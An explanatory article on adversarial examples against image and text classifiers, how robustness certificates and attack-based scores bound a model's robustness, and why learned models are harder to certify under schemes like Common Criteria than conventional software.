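# Security certificates and the adversarial robustness of machine-learning models

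## What is a security certificate for a learned model, and what would it have to show?

A security certificate is a certification body's written statement that a product met specified security requirements when evaluators examined it. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, face-recognition systems and chatbots all contain learned models, and people attack all of them. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its input to make it fail.

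Certifying that a model is robust would require evidence that is hard to obtain. Evaluators mostly measure robustness by attacking the model and counting its errors, but a better attack raises that count even though the model hasn't changed.

### Adversarial examples

Much of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. It computes a score for every class and returns the one with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, nine years before researchers showed that deep neural networks for images had the same weakness.

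The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, a network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, classified the original picture as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the attack, it classified the picture as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture. The attack changed each number in the image by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look identical to a person.

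Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. The attacker moves every input number by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε × m × n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same. If ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the score moves by 0.007 across 100 inputs and by 10.5 across the 150,000 or so numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A change too small to see in any pixel can therefore alter the model's output. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the explanation to apply, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. NIST mentions another possible cause, that models rely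 on image features that do not match human perception.

### Threat models, budgets and norms

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, what they know and what resources they have. Without limits on the changes, an attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, which would change the classifier's output without revealing a flaw in it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

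A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as malicious. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same limits, but the converse does not hold.

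A threat model usually defines an attacker's capabilities by limiting how much they can change an input. The largest change allowed is the perturbation budget, again written ε, and its size is measured with a norm. Three norms are common in the literature. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes, the ℓ2 norm is their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

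The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that an attacker raises 100 of them by 0.01 each. The change measures 1 in ℓ1, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. If the attacker instead changes only one value, from 0 to 1, the change measures 1 in all three norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows the first change but not the second, while an ℓ1 budget of 1 allows both. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets an attacker move every colour value by up to eight of the 255 steps on its scale.

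### Two meanings of "certificate"

A security certificate is a legal and commercial document. The European Union's Cybersecurity Act, as published in the Union's legal database EUR-Lex, defines a European cybersecurity certificate as a document in which a relevant body attests that a product, service or process has been evaluated against the specific security requirements of a European scheme. The people who rely on the certificate have usually not done any testing themselves. A recital in *TITLE III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition of the Act, describes companies that may have to certify a product in several member states to take part in public procurement there.

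According to another recital of the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), information for consumers should stress that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee complete security. The rules of the EUCC, the Union's scheme for information-technology products, as published on EUR-Lex (2025), use a graded level to indicate how much work evaluators did to establish a product's resistance to the exploitation of its flaws. The level therefore describes how thoroughly evaluators searched for flaws, and they may still have missed some even at a high level.

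A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's prediction stays the same for every input in a stated region, typically every input within some distance, called the certified radius, of one particular image. A program called a verifier or prover computes the certificate; no official body issues it. Researchers use certificates to compare models and training methods, with applications such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis in mind. Their practical use is still limited. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe certification research as remaining at a low level of technological readiness.

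Some certificates cover a product and others cover a single input, so a buyer who reads "certified robust" on a data sheet could easily think the claim covers the product when it covers only single inputs. Cullen and colleagues worry about this confusion, and argue that talk of guarantees may lead the people who deploy a model to skip other protections. The result, they say, could be "security theater". They object mainly to how people present and understand the proofs, and accept that a guarantee holds within its threat model whatever method the attacker uses.

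### What attacks and proofs establish

Ordinary testing is weak evidence of robustness because the failures that matter can be extremely rare among random inputs, whereas an attacker searches for them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

They call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. One successful attack on an image proves that the model isn't robust on that image, and anyone can check the result by running the altered input through the model again. A failed attack shows almost nothing, because it may have missed an adversarial example that exists within the budget. A proof of robustness rules out every attack within its threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover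 attacks outside that model.

A sound prover never certifies a non-robust input as robust, but it may well fail to certify an input that is robust. Exact answers take a lot of computation, so most provers use conservative approximations. A prover that certifies every robust input is called complete, and completeness can require an impractical amount of computing time.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 test images, a fixed threat model, two attacks and a sound prover. An image counts as defeated if either attack makes the model misclassify it, or if the model already misclassified it without an attack. Attack A defeats 30 images. Attacks A and B together defeat 42, so B adds 12. The prover certifies 45.

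| Outcome | Images | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A succeeds | 30 | not robust |
| Attack A fails, attack B succeeds | 12 | not robust |
| Both attacks fail, no proof | 13 | unknown |
| Proved robust | 45 | robust |

The number of robust images lies between 45 and 58. An evaluator who had only attack A would have reported 70, which is at least 12 too many. Attack B could defeat far fewer images than A and still reduce the number of undefeated images, provided that it defeated different ones. A better attack could defeat some of the 13 unknown images, and a better prover could certify others. If an attack defeated an image that the prover had certified, one of the two programs would contain a mistake.

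Researchers report the same quantities as percentages. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried, here 58%. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a prover has shown to be robust at the given budget, here 45%. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, define the quantity that everyone actually wants, the true robust accuracy, as the share of inputs that really are robust under the threat model. It obeys

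certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy.

In one illustration, using a network that reads handwritten digits, attacks showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust. A fast prover certified 14% of the images, a slower one certified 22%, and the two in sequence certified 36%. Because 14% and 22% add up to 36%, the two provers must have certified almost entirely different images. Using either prover alone would have made the network look much less robust than it is.

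The gap between the limits varies enormously. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and tested both at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They trained the first on adversarial examples. It kept 41.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, but their prover certified none of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds, and they put its certified accuracy at about zero. They trained the second to make its robustness easier to prove, and it reached 36.69% under the same attacks and 35.84% certified. The first network did five points better under attack, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about zero to 42%, while the second's is known to within one point. An issuing body that had to certify a figure could do so only for the second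 network, though it would be certifying a poor classifier that gets just 53.69% of unaltered images right, against 73.55% for the first.

Results for text can be even worse. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines document classifiers against an attacker who replaces words with synonyms. Depending on the training run, one conventionally trained model correctly classified 85% to 88.5% of unaltered documents and 50.5% to 53.5% under attack. The provers certified none of its predictions, so according to the paper, the true robust accuracy is known only to lie between 0% and about 50%.

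### The gaps a security certificate must close

Even a narrow interval applies only to specific test inputs, one threat model and one version of the model. There are three gaps between that result and a security certificate, which is a claim about a product in use.

One gap lies between the attacks that the evaluators tried and the best attack that exists. If the evidence consists of failed attacks, any weakness in the search for attacks also weakens the certificate. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against relatively weak attackers when they were published and then failed against stronger ones. On certification, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model that passed a test with a poor attack may still be easy to fool. A proof closes this gap for the inputs it covers, but Carlini and colleagues point out that it does not extend to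 inputs outside the test set, which are the ones a deployed model will meet.

Real attackers also need not keep their changes within the norm bound that a threat model assumes. NIST reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by mathematical optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, some by people in masks. A mask changes a large patch of the picture by far more than 8/255, so a proof for changes up to that size does not cover it. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-based threat models are "highly limited", but defend them by arguing that a model which fails against small perturbations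 will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That argument supports refusing a certificate to a model that fails the test much more strongly than it supports granting one to a model that passes.

The last gap is between the model the evaluators analysed and the model the customer runs. A proof applies to a mathematical function, but the customer runs software, which may round numbers differently or contain bugs. Cullen and colleagues warn that guarantees are worthless if they do not hold in deployed code. They cite differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals. Its proofs assumed exact arithmetic, and researchers later built attacks that exploited how computers round numbers.

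## Why is a learned model harder to certify than conventional software?

Certification bodies have certified the security of conventional products for decades, and their evaluators also rely partly on attacks. The best-known method is Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) that laboratories apply to products such as smart cards, operating systems and network equipment.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

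A passage of the Common Criteria standard, reprinted in atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), distinguishes two properties that security controls should have. They should be sufficient, meaning they would counter the threats if they worked as claimed, and correct, meaning they do work as claimed. Many buyers lack the expertise to judge either property and don't want to take the developer's word for it, so they order an evaluation.

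An evaluation begins by defining the target of evaluation, a particular version of a product in a particular configuration. The developer then writes a security target, a document that sets out the threats to the product, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security requirements the developer claims it meets. A security target can claim conformity with a protection profile, which is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product, such as passport chips or firewalls.

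Evaluators check that the security target makes sense and then compare the product with it. The evaluators' manual, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), has separate chapters on the product's design, its user guidance and how the developer builds, delivers and repairs it. The design evidence can run from a functional specification down to the source code. Evaluators may examine a sample of some evidence. If the sample contains errors, they have to doubt the whole set, and correcting those errors may not remove the doubt.

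How much of this work they do depends on the assurance level. The 2022 edition kept the seven standard levels, EAL1 to EAL7, from its predecessor, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024). A higher level requires more design evidence and a more determined search for weaknesses, but not more security features.

In vulnerability analysis, evaluators search public sources for weaknesses, then study the product's documents for unreported ones, list the candidates and try to exploit them. They test only up to a stated strength of attacker. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish certification body FMV, calls a vulnerability "residual" if only a stronger attacker could exploit it. Evaluators report some residual vulnerabilities but don't have to test them. The manual grades attackers as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High, and at the second of the five levels of vulnerability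 analysis, the product has to resist only Basic ones. A certified product can therefore have a weakness that its evaluators know about and that a somewhat stronger attacker could exploit. FMV adds that evaluators typically won't recognise weaknesses that take far more effort to exploit than the level demands.

ISO/IEC (2022) distinguishes this attack-based approach from specification-based evaluation, in which evaluators work from a fixed list of activities in the applicable specification. The list makes results easier to compare between laboratories, but evaluators are more likely to miss attacks that appeared after it was written.

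### Points for the attacker's effort

Evaluators measure an attacker's strength as attack potential, a total of points for the effort an attack takes. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft update of rules from the EU's cybersecurity agency, evaluators award points for time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge of the product and access to samples. They award these points twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another card using a script from whoever found it.

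Suppose an expert takes seven weeks to work out how to extract a secret key from a card by measuring its power consumption. The expert has laboratory equipment worth €50,000 and a design document that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. A less skilled person with the same equipment could then repeat the attack in three days.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
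| Time | over a month: 5 | under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | restricted: 2 | nothing beyond the script: 0 |
| Samples | fewer than 10: 0 | fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

The attack scores 25 points. Evaluators have to justify every value, and the developer can challenge them. If the two sides can't agree, the certification body decides.

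A card's score can fall even if the card has not changed. A new attack's score includes the time and skill spent inventing it, until the certification body decides that the invention no longer counts. If a proficient person would then need three weeks to find the attack, the half of the score for finding it would drop from 15 to 10, and the total from 25 to 20. ENISA also expects to revise the tables from time to time, because computers get faster and laboratory tools get cheaper.

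A conventional security certificate depends on the attacks that evaluators know, much as a robustness score does. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the most demanding level of vulnerability analysis, but somebody may well invent a better attack the following year.

I would expect this to fail more often than it seems to.

Several things still help it work tolerably. Attacking a card takes hardware, samples and skilled labour, so exploiting a known weakness can cost more than it earns. Evaluators also read the design, and sometimes the source code, which can expose weaknesses that no attack has used yet. Developers can usually locate and repair a flaw once somebody finds it. Operators can also limit the damage. In ENISA's example, the operator deactivates a card's keys within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. However, if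 every card holds the same system-wide keys, even an attack that takes a year could be worthwhile.

### Formal proof

Formal verification gives stronger evidence that doesn't depend on known attacks. People state precisely what a program should do, prove mathematically that it does so for every input, and have a computer check the proof.

The standard example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs). Klein's *Correct OS kernel?* describes a specification of what the kernel does in response to every possible input, and a proof that its C code always follows it. The proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof script is 200,000 lines long, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it.

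Before the proof of the seL4 kernel, debugging and more than six months of internal use in student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code. The proof found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or changes that a programmer hadn't carried through everywhere, but almost all of them could crash the kernel or open a security hole. Klein still declined to say that the group had proved seL4 secure, because security would have to be defined separately. The proof also assumes that the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code work correctly, so an attacker would look for flaws in those.

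*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Klein considered the verification cheap. Using a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code, he estimated that a Common Criteria certificate at EAL6 would cost $87 million, compared with a generous estimate of $6 million for the proof. The comparison is rough, Klein has a stake in it, and a certificate covers more than the code. But he points out that even EAL7 requires proofs only about the design.

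Formal verification of software has since come to require much less effort. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

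Nobody wrote specifications for these libraries; the project took them from fuzz harnesses, small test programs that developers already use to feed a library random data and see whether it crashes. Software turned each harness into a theorem that the compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate program checked it, so nobody had to trust Claude. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version.

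Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually calls a library in only one way. In their example, the harness opens a stream of data, reads from it once and closes it. The proof is valid, but it misses a bug in the reading function, which checks each request against the total size of the stream instead of what is left. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for another 40, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. They have released broader harnesses for 29 libraries, meant to cover every legitimate sequence of calls, and invited others to prove them. Formal proof removes the dependence on known attacks, but somebody still has to choose the right statement to prove.

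### No specification of the right output

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, starts from the European rule that aircraft systems must safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable conditions. Developers of conventional software show this by writing down requirements and testing the code against them. For a program that finds runways in camera images, they would have to describe every way a runway can look, in any weather or light and with any camera fault. Nobody can do that, so developers collect millions of images and must show that these represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

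Plenty of conventional software has no full specification either. Andrews and Zhang (2026) note in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has no precise written definition, and that in practice "Python" means whatever its main implementation does. They had AI agents translate parts of that implementation into a language for machine-checked proofs. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. People can therefore write much of a missing specification after the software already exists.

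The same exercise wouldn't help with the runway detector. Its weights and arithmetic already define exactly what it computes, but nobody can write down what it should compute. An engineer can tell whether any one picture shows a runway, but can't turn that ability into a rule.

Provers avoid this problem by proving a property that requires no knowledge of the task. For the libraries, they proved that the program doesn't crash, and for a classifier, they prove that the prediction stays the same within the perturbation budget. A crash is nearly always a fault, but a changed prediction is a fault only if the picture still shows the same thing, so the property makes sense only for budgets small enough that nobody would dispute that it does. The certificates also don't show that the predictions are correct, since a model that gave every picture the same label would have perfect certificates.

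For recognition tasks, then, this is a difference in kind, but it doesn't apply to every learned model. If developers train a network to reproduce a table of numbers, the table is its specification.

### Parts that mean little alone

Aviation standards require developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Vidot and colleagues say that machine learning breaks this link, because no weight in a trained model corresponds to a requirement. A reviewer who sees a weight of 0.013 cannot tell whether that value is right.

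Anyone with the model can reproduce each of its operations, but people can't follow how all the operations interact. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) therefore prefer the term "glass box" to the usual "black box" in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz. The layers of a network also specialise to some extent. In an image classifier, the first layer typically learns to detect edges and corners, and later layers respond to things like a dog's eye or the wheel of a car.

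Conventional programs can't always be divided into parts that can be checked separately, either. The seL4 proof needed about 80 statements that always hold of the kernel's data, and the ones about who may use which memory affect almost every part of the kernel. The difference between conventional programs and learned models therefore seems to be one of degree, although a very large one. If a verifier could prove a requirement for the model as a whole, nobody would need to trace it to individual weights and justify each one, but the computation that such proofs take grows quickly with the size of the network.

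### Errors without a location

One of the seL4 bugs involved a chip that returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code checked for 255, but one line checked for zero. A programmer can identify that line, and correcting it removes every failure it caused.

Nobody can point to a faulty weight that made the network classify the panda as a gibbon. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, the error is spread over many weights, each of which may be reasonable. Such failures are not rare. For more than half of its test images, Melis and colleagues' first network failed either on the image itself or on an input very close to it.

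Code coverage, a familiar measure of testing, is also of little use for a learned model. Klein gives a fragment of C that divides x by y if x is smaller and y by x otherwise. Two tests are enough to run every line and take every branch, yet they can miss both of the cases in which the program divides by zero. Coverage is therefore an imperfect measure for conventional code, but an unexecuted line at least shows the tester where a test is missing. A single picture runs practically every line of a typical image classifier, so the tester learns almost nothing from coverage.

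Under the Common Criteria rule on samples, the errors in any realistic test set would cast doubt on the whole model. A certificate for a learned model would have to state a rate of error instead. Statistics can supply one. Vidot and colleagues discuss bounds of the form

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ g) ≥ 1 − δ,

where r is the true error rate, r̂ is the measured one, g is the largest gap between them that the bound allows and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For n independent test inputs that played no part in training, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives δ = 2 × exp(−2ng²). With 10,000 test images and δ at 5%, g comes to about 1.4 percentage points.

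The same formula works for certified accuracy. It limits how far the share of provable images among new images can differ from the share in the test set, which partly answers the complaint that proofs cover only the test set. But it assumes that the new images come from the same source as the test set. Winter and colleagues say most machine-learning methods make this assumption, and an attacker has no reason to respect it. If a prover can certify 45% of images, the attacker can start from one of the other 55% and reuse any attack that works.

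Smart cards are a partial precedent for certifying learned models. A card's power consumption varies with the data it is processing, which can reveal a key even if all its code is correct. Evaluators rate how much effort it takes to recover the key and don't require that nothing leaks. Certification can therefore handle weaknesses that have no single location, and the difference between learned models and conventional software is again one of degree.

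### No local patch

Common Criteria allows for changes to products. When evaluators examine a product built from certified components, they account for any patches made since those components were evaluated, mainly by reading a public report on the changes. This is reasonable when a patch alters a few lines of code and the developer can identify which functions use them.

Suppose a simple spam filter scores each message by adding up a weight for each word, and it lets through a fraudulent message containing the word "invoice". Raising the weight of "invoice" would catch the message, but would also raise the score of every legitimate message that contains the word. In a deep network, each weight can affect the output for a huge range of inputs, and ordinary retraining adjusts most or all of the weights at once. After retraining, an attack that previously failed may succeed, and the old model's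 robustness certificate does not apply to the new model.

A software patch can also affect distant parts of a program. Klein's list of bugs includes side effects that broke rules elsewhere in the kernel, and Claude had to prove its theorems again for each patched library. A developer can also leave a model unchanged and change the program around it, for example by blocking a known adversarial image, though this does little against a slightly different one. The difference between software and models is therefore one of degree. It mainly means more work for evaluators, who have to repeat nearly all their work on the model after each retraining.

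Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) write in *AI Security Assurance* that a consistent level of security is hard to maintain partly because AI models constantly evolve. Whether a model keeps changing depends on its developer. Vidot and colleagues consider only models that finish training before installation, which avoids the problem of a model learning after its evaluation.

### Dependence on training data

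Aircraft software has long used databases and configuration files, as Vidot and colleagues point out, but in machine learning the data determine what the program does. The data must be correctly labelled and must also represent the situations that the model will meet. A model trained only on summer pictures of runways may fail in snow. Mistakes in handling data can also make a model look better than it is. Winter and colleagues mention developers who report performance on the training data as if it were performance on new data, and say that such errors are often hard to detect afterwards. Someone who can tamper with the data might also plant a backdoor in the model.

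Evaluators of conventional products already inspect development sites, tools and delivery procedures, and they could protect and review training data in the same way. But they would learn less from it than from source code, which often lets a reviewer work out what a program will do with a particular input. Someone who looks through a million training photographs may notice that none of them show snow, but won't discover which invisible change to an image will make the model miss a runway. Learned models therefore differ from conventional software in degree when it comes to dependence on outside material, but their behaviour is hard to predict from that material because of the missing specification.

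### No settled scale of effort

The perturbation budget limits the size of a change but doesn't measure how hard the change is to find. Two attackers with the same budget can differ enormously in skill, time and computing power. Shukla and colleagues borrow terms such as "target of evaluation" and "assurance level" for their AI framework, but they base the levels on the remaining risk and do not score an attacker's effort. They have not yet tested the framework in practice.

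Suppose a proficient attacker with an ordinary computer and a public copy of an image classifier uses a published method to find an adversarial example in an afternoon. Under ENISA's smart-card tables, that earns one point for time, two for expertise and one for equipment. A layman could then submit the altered picture in minutes, which adds two points for equipment. The total is 6, compared with 25 for the attack on the card.

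If the developer had guarded the model closely enough for its weights to count as "critical" information, the total would rise to 12, and half of the points would come from secrecy, which Carlini and colleagues advise defenders not to rely on. The other factors also suit models poorly. Counting samples makes sense for cards that an attacker destroys one after another, but an attacker who has a model can copy it freely. For an attacker without a copy, the number of queries would be a better measure.

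None of this rules out a scale for learned models. A group of industry experts wrote the smart-card tables for one type of product because the general Common Criteria method wasn't detailed enough for it, and machine-learning experts could do the same. They would have to keep revising the result, as the smart-card experts do. Lim and colleagues observe that AI is making conventional vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit too, so points for time and expertise may not stay valid for long for any kind of product.

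### The ordinary software in an AI product

Most AI products consist largely of conventional software. A face-recognition gate contains a camera driver, an encrypted database, an update mechanism and the code that multiplies the weights, and evaluators can examine all of these by the usual methods. Winter and colleagues take this view in their audit catalogue, which covers secure software development alongside data quality, functional requirements, data protection and ethics. In 2021 they limited the catalogue to low-risk uses of models trained on labelled examples, and thought that certification of applications such as fully autonomous robots working among people was still some time away.

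Common Criteria already has a way to combine components whose security depends on one another. One component's security target may contain an assumption about another, and the evaluators of the combined product check that the assumption holds. For an AI product, the safest assumption would be that the model may give any output. If the surrounding software keeps the product safe whatever the model outputs, evaluators can certify that protection without knowing how robust the model is. A program that lets a model suggest file names, but never lets it delete files, could be certified this way.

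The approach does much less for products whose security function is the model's own decision. Evaluators could certify that nobody can read the gate's database or install a false update. But even if the surrounding software is sound, the classifier may still let through a stranger in a carefully made mask.

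## How much does a robustness score depend on the attack used to measure it?

For about a decade, researchers have tested published defences for image classifiers by attacking them. A better attack on the same model has often lowered its robustness score by tens of percentage points.

### How an attack looks for errors

Most attacks on image classifiers use a gradient. The attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient shows how fast the loss would rise if each number in the image went up slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on the panda took one step in the direction that raises the loss. Deep networks aren't quite linear, so the best direction changes along the way, and later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The standard method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ budget it repeats

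new image = clip(image + s × sign(gradient)),

where s is the size of a step and "clip" pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), simple algorithms like PGD that need little computation break image defences far more effectively than any human could, whereas attacks on ordinary computer systems still depend mostly on human ingenuity. But PGD works only if following the gradient increases the loss and a higher loss brings the attacker closer to success. Many defences failed to meet one of these conditions, usually by accident, and their developers mistook PGD's failure for robustness.

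### Defences that hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences without proofs that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design made the gradient useless to an attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model its developers had chosen.

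Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, but just above 0.7 another zero flips to a one. The network's output stays flat and then jumps, so PGD has no slope to follow.

The developers knew this and wrote a special attack for stepped inputs. They also used adversarial training, which teaches the model to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. Under their attack, the network kept 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the staircase with a smooth ramp to calculate the gradient, but kept the real staircase for the network's predictions. Their attack with this approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 30%.

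Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The network was trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

In the original results, adversarial examples that the developers had made on a different network cut the accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% that remained under their white-box attack. The white-box attack must therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

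Other defences used randomness to hide the gradient. One resized each image by a random amount and padded the edges before classifying it, so the gradient for one random size was wrong for the next. Its developers tried an attack on a small set of fixed sizes, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called a wider attack computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced the accuracy to zero. A third group of defences ran so many layers of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew too large. PixelDefend, for example, used a second network to clean up the image first, and its accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

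Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- An unlimited budget doesn't give the attacker a 100% success rate, although it lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

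These checks are cheap and an evaluator could easily require them, but Athalye and colleagues warn that they may not catch every case.

### Adaptive attacks that had not adapted enough

The obvious remedy was to require adaptive attacks, and researchers largely adopted it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose developers used adaptive attacks to test them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then tested thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences and broke all of them using only well-known techniques. In many cases the developers had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

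One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps around and the gradient is valid only over a minute distance. The defense's developers intended this to defeat gradient attacks and reported 50.0% robust accuracy with adversarial training, but they had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and noticed that it was finding adversarial examples almost by chance. They then averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps, exposed the general slope of the loss, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

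The defence in The Odds are Odd shows what happens when an attack optimises the wrong loss. It tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and measuring how the class scores change. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD pushes an image as far as it can into the wrong class, which leaves the model abnormally confident. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the prediction back. The detector recognised both patterns, but an attack doesn't have to produce either.

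Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the classifier's scores for it matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the altered images. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier got every image wrong.

| Defence | Robust accuracy reported by its developers | Robust accuracy under the later attack |
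|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

All four rows use an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The random-resizing figures are for ImageNet and the others for CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and colleagues criticise the evidence for the defences, but say that some versions of the underlying ideas may well improve robustness. They contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before publishing. One group never replied, and the others agreed that the attacks worked.

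Plain adversarial training has held up much better. Under Athalye and colleagues' attacks in 2018, the best-known version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the main public leaderboard now lists it at 44.04%. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and doesn't transfer between threat models. The paper concludes that no existing defence satisfactorily combines scalability, proofs and practical robustness.

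### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robustness scores can't be compared if each developer chooses their own attacks. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests all entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing them badly. The black-box attacks don't use the gradient, so they may succeed where it is hidden.

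RobustBench also excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Randomness can also make a score hard to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence that got 5 to 10% of unaltered images wrong by chance each time it ran, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the defence misclassified it.

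In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Its developers used 300 million synthetic images in training. Accuracy under attack has risen from 44.04% in 2018, but for about a fifth of the test images, the attacks still turn a correct classification into an error with changes that a person would hardly notice.

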